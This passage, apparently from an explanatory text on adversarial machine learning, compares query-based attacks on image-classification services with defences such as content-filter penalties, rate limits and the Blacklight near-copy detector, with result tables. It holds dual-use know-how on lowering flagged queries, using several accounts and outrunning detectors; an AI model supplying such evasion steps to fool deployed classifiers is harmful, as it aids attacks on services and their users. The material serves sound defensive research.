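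Salmani and colleagues adapt two parts of existing label-only attacks to any value of c. The first is the search for the decision boundary between an unflagged image and the flagged original. Binary search tests the midpoint, which is flagged about half the time. Their version tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged image to the flagged one, which is ordinary binary search when c = 1. With c = 99, the first test is 1% of the way along. It has a 1% chance of being flagged, which counts as 99 unflagged queries, and a 99% chance of being unflagged, which counts as one, so the two outcomes contribute equally to the expected total.

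The second part is the gradient estimate, for which HopSkipJump submits randomly shifted copies of an image on the boundary. About half of them are flagged. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of these shifts slightly into the unflagged region, so fewer images are flagged. They give each flagged answer more weight because it is rarer. If 90% of the images are unflagged, a flagged answer counts nine times as much as an unflagged one.

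They tested the changes on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the median L2 distance for HopSkipJump on one classifier, with the same total cost for both versions.

| c | Total cost | Original attack | Both changes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 5% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 14% |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 48% |

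Salmani and colleagues claim improvements of up to 40%. They attribute a reduction of about that size to the new gradient estimate alone when c is 100 or 1,000, but for CGBA, the strongest attack they modified, the reduction was only 27% at c = 100. The gain is small when c is 2 or 5. X's limits put a content filter in the range where the method helps most.

Score-based attacks do worse when flagged queries count against an account, even if the filter returns scores. SimBA and Square Attack start from the flagged original and stop at the first unflagged image, so every query except the last is a violation. If each account allows ten violations, Square Attack's median of 31 queries on Inception v3 would use up three accounts, and SimBA's mean of 1,665 on a ResNet-50 would use up more than 160.

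### Rate limits

A limit of 2,400 queries a day would hardly affect Square Attack, which needed a mean of 221 queries per image on Inception v3. The targeted NES attack needed a median of 11,550 queries, so it would take nearly five days per image. The label-only attack that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018 would take about three years per image, though later label-only attacks need far fewer queries.

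An attacker with ten accounts can send queries ten times as fast as an attacker with one, so a per-account rate limit is less effective the more accounts the owner lets one person open.

### Detecting near-copies

Query-based attacks submit many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the attacks by this pattern. The detector is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier queries.

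Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) built Blacklight, a detector fast enough for a service with millions of queries. It handles each image as follows.

1. Round the pixel values to coarse levels, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and slide a window of 20 numbers along it. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 windows.
3. Turn the contents of each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents. A secret value in the calculation keeps attackers from predicting the hashes.
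4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the image if it shares more than a set number of hashes, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

The fingerprints come from all users, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four datasets against five attacks, including NES, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. It usually flagged an attack within two to six queries. The Boundary Attack took up to about 40 queries to flag because it starts from a different image. When the service rejected every flagged image, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

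Harmless images, such as successive stills from a security camera, can also resemble one another. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack queries with camera stills and ordinary photographs to compare Blacklight with their own detector, which adds a second check on groups of similar images. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence in the first image's class tends to drift, whereas in a group of camera stills it should vary without a pattern. The table gives averages over five attacks.

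| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught / false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% / 31% | 91% / 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% / 0% | 54% / 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |

The false-alarm rate averaged 6% and reached 9% in the test with the Boundary Attack, although the abstract gives 6% as the maximum.

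The second check also takes time because it needs at least 15 similar queries. On ImageNet, the detector took up to about 45 queries to identify an attack, but half of Square Attack's successes on an undefended ResNet-50 took 11 or fewer. Many such attacks would succeed before the detector had enough queries to identify them, so the owner would learn of them only afterwards, if at all.

Attackers who adapt their queries to the detector have also weakened several detectors that rely on similarity, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

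### Why tree search is especially exposed

Feature-guided search depends on making a very large number of queries quickly. It could make 60,000 queries in a minute on the attacker's own machine, but the same number would take 25 days under a limit of 2,400 a day.

The queries of feature-guided search are also easy to recognise. In Blacklight, changing one dimension of a CIFAR-10 image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it replaces about a third of one hash in a fingerprint of 50. Changing nine dimensions would replace only about three hashes. Blacklight would probably flag the second image of the search and nearly every image after it. None of the detector tests described here included feature-guided search, but its moves are at least as small as those of the attacks the detectors caught.

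A content filter would also penalise the search heavily. The search's random plays start at or near the original image and stop once the label changes, so almost every query is a violation.

Altered scores are less of a problem for Wicker and colleagues' version, because it needs only the label and the distance from the original. In Wu and colleagues' version, wrong scores would distort both the ranking of dimensions and the A* search.

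### The network is as vulnerable as before

These measures leave the network's parameters unchanged, so, like gradient masking, they make adversarial examples harder to find but don't remove them. Anyone who obtains the parameters can run PGD on their own machine, where there are no altered scores, penalties, rate limits or detectors. If a tester runs Square Attack through GCD with a budget of 1,000 queries and 69% of the correctly classified images survive, that figure describes the service with that defence and budget. The ResNet-18 behind it has no adversarial training, and a good gradient-based attack with the same L∞ limit would probably fool it on almost every image.

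A transfer attack doesn't need the classifier's parameters. The attacker submits only the finished image, so a detector has no near-copies to compare. Li and colleagues leave such attacks outside Blacklight's scope and recommend combining it with adversarial training, which, unlike Blacklight, changes the network.
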